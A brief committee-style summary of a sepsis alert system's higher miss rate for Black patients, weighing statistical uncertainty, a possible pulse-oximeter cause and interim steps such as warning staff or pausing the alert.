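The system misses Black patients with sepsis about twice as often as other patients. The gap is 17 percentage points, plus or minus about eight, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It was almost as large last quarter, so the new fault didn't cause it. One possible cause is the pulse oximeter, which is less accurate in people with darker skin. While the committee investigates, it should warn staff that the absence of an alert is less reassuring for these patients, and consider stopping the alert if its owner can't correct the problem.
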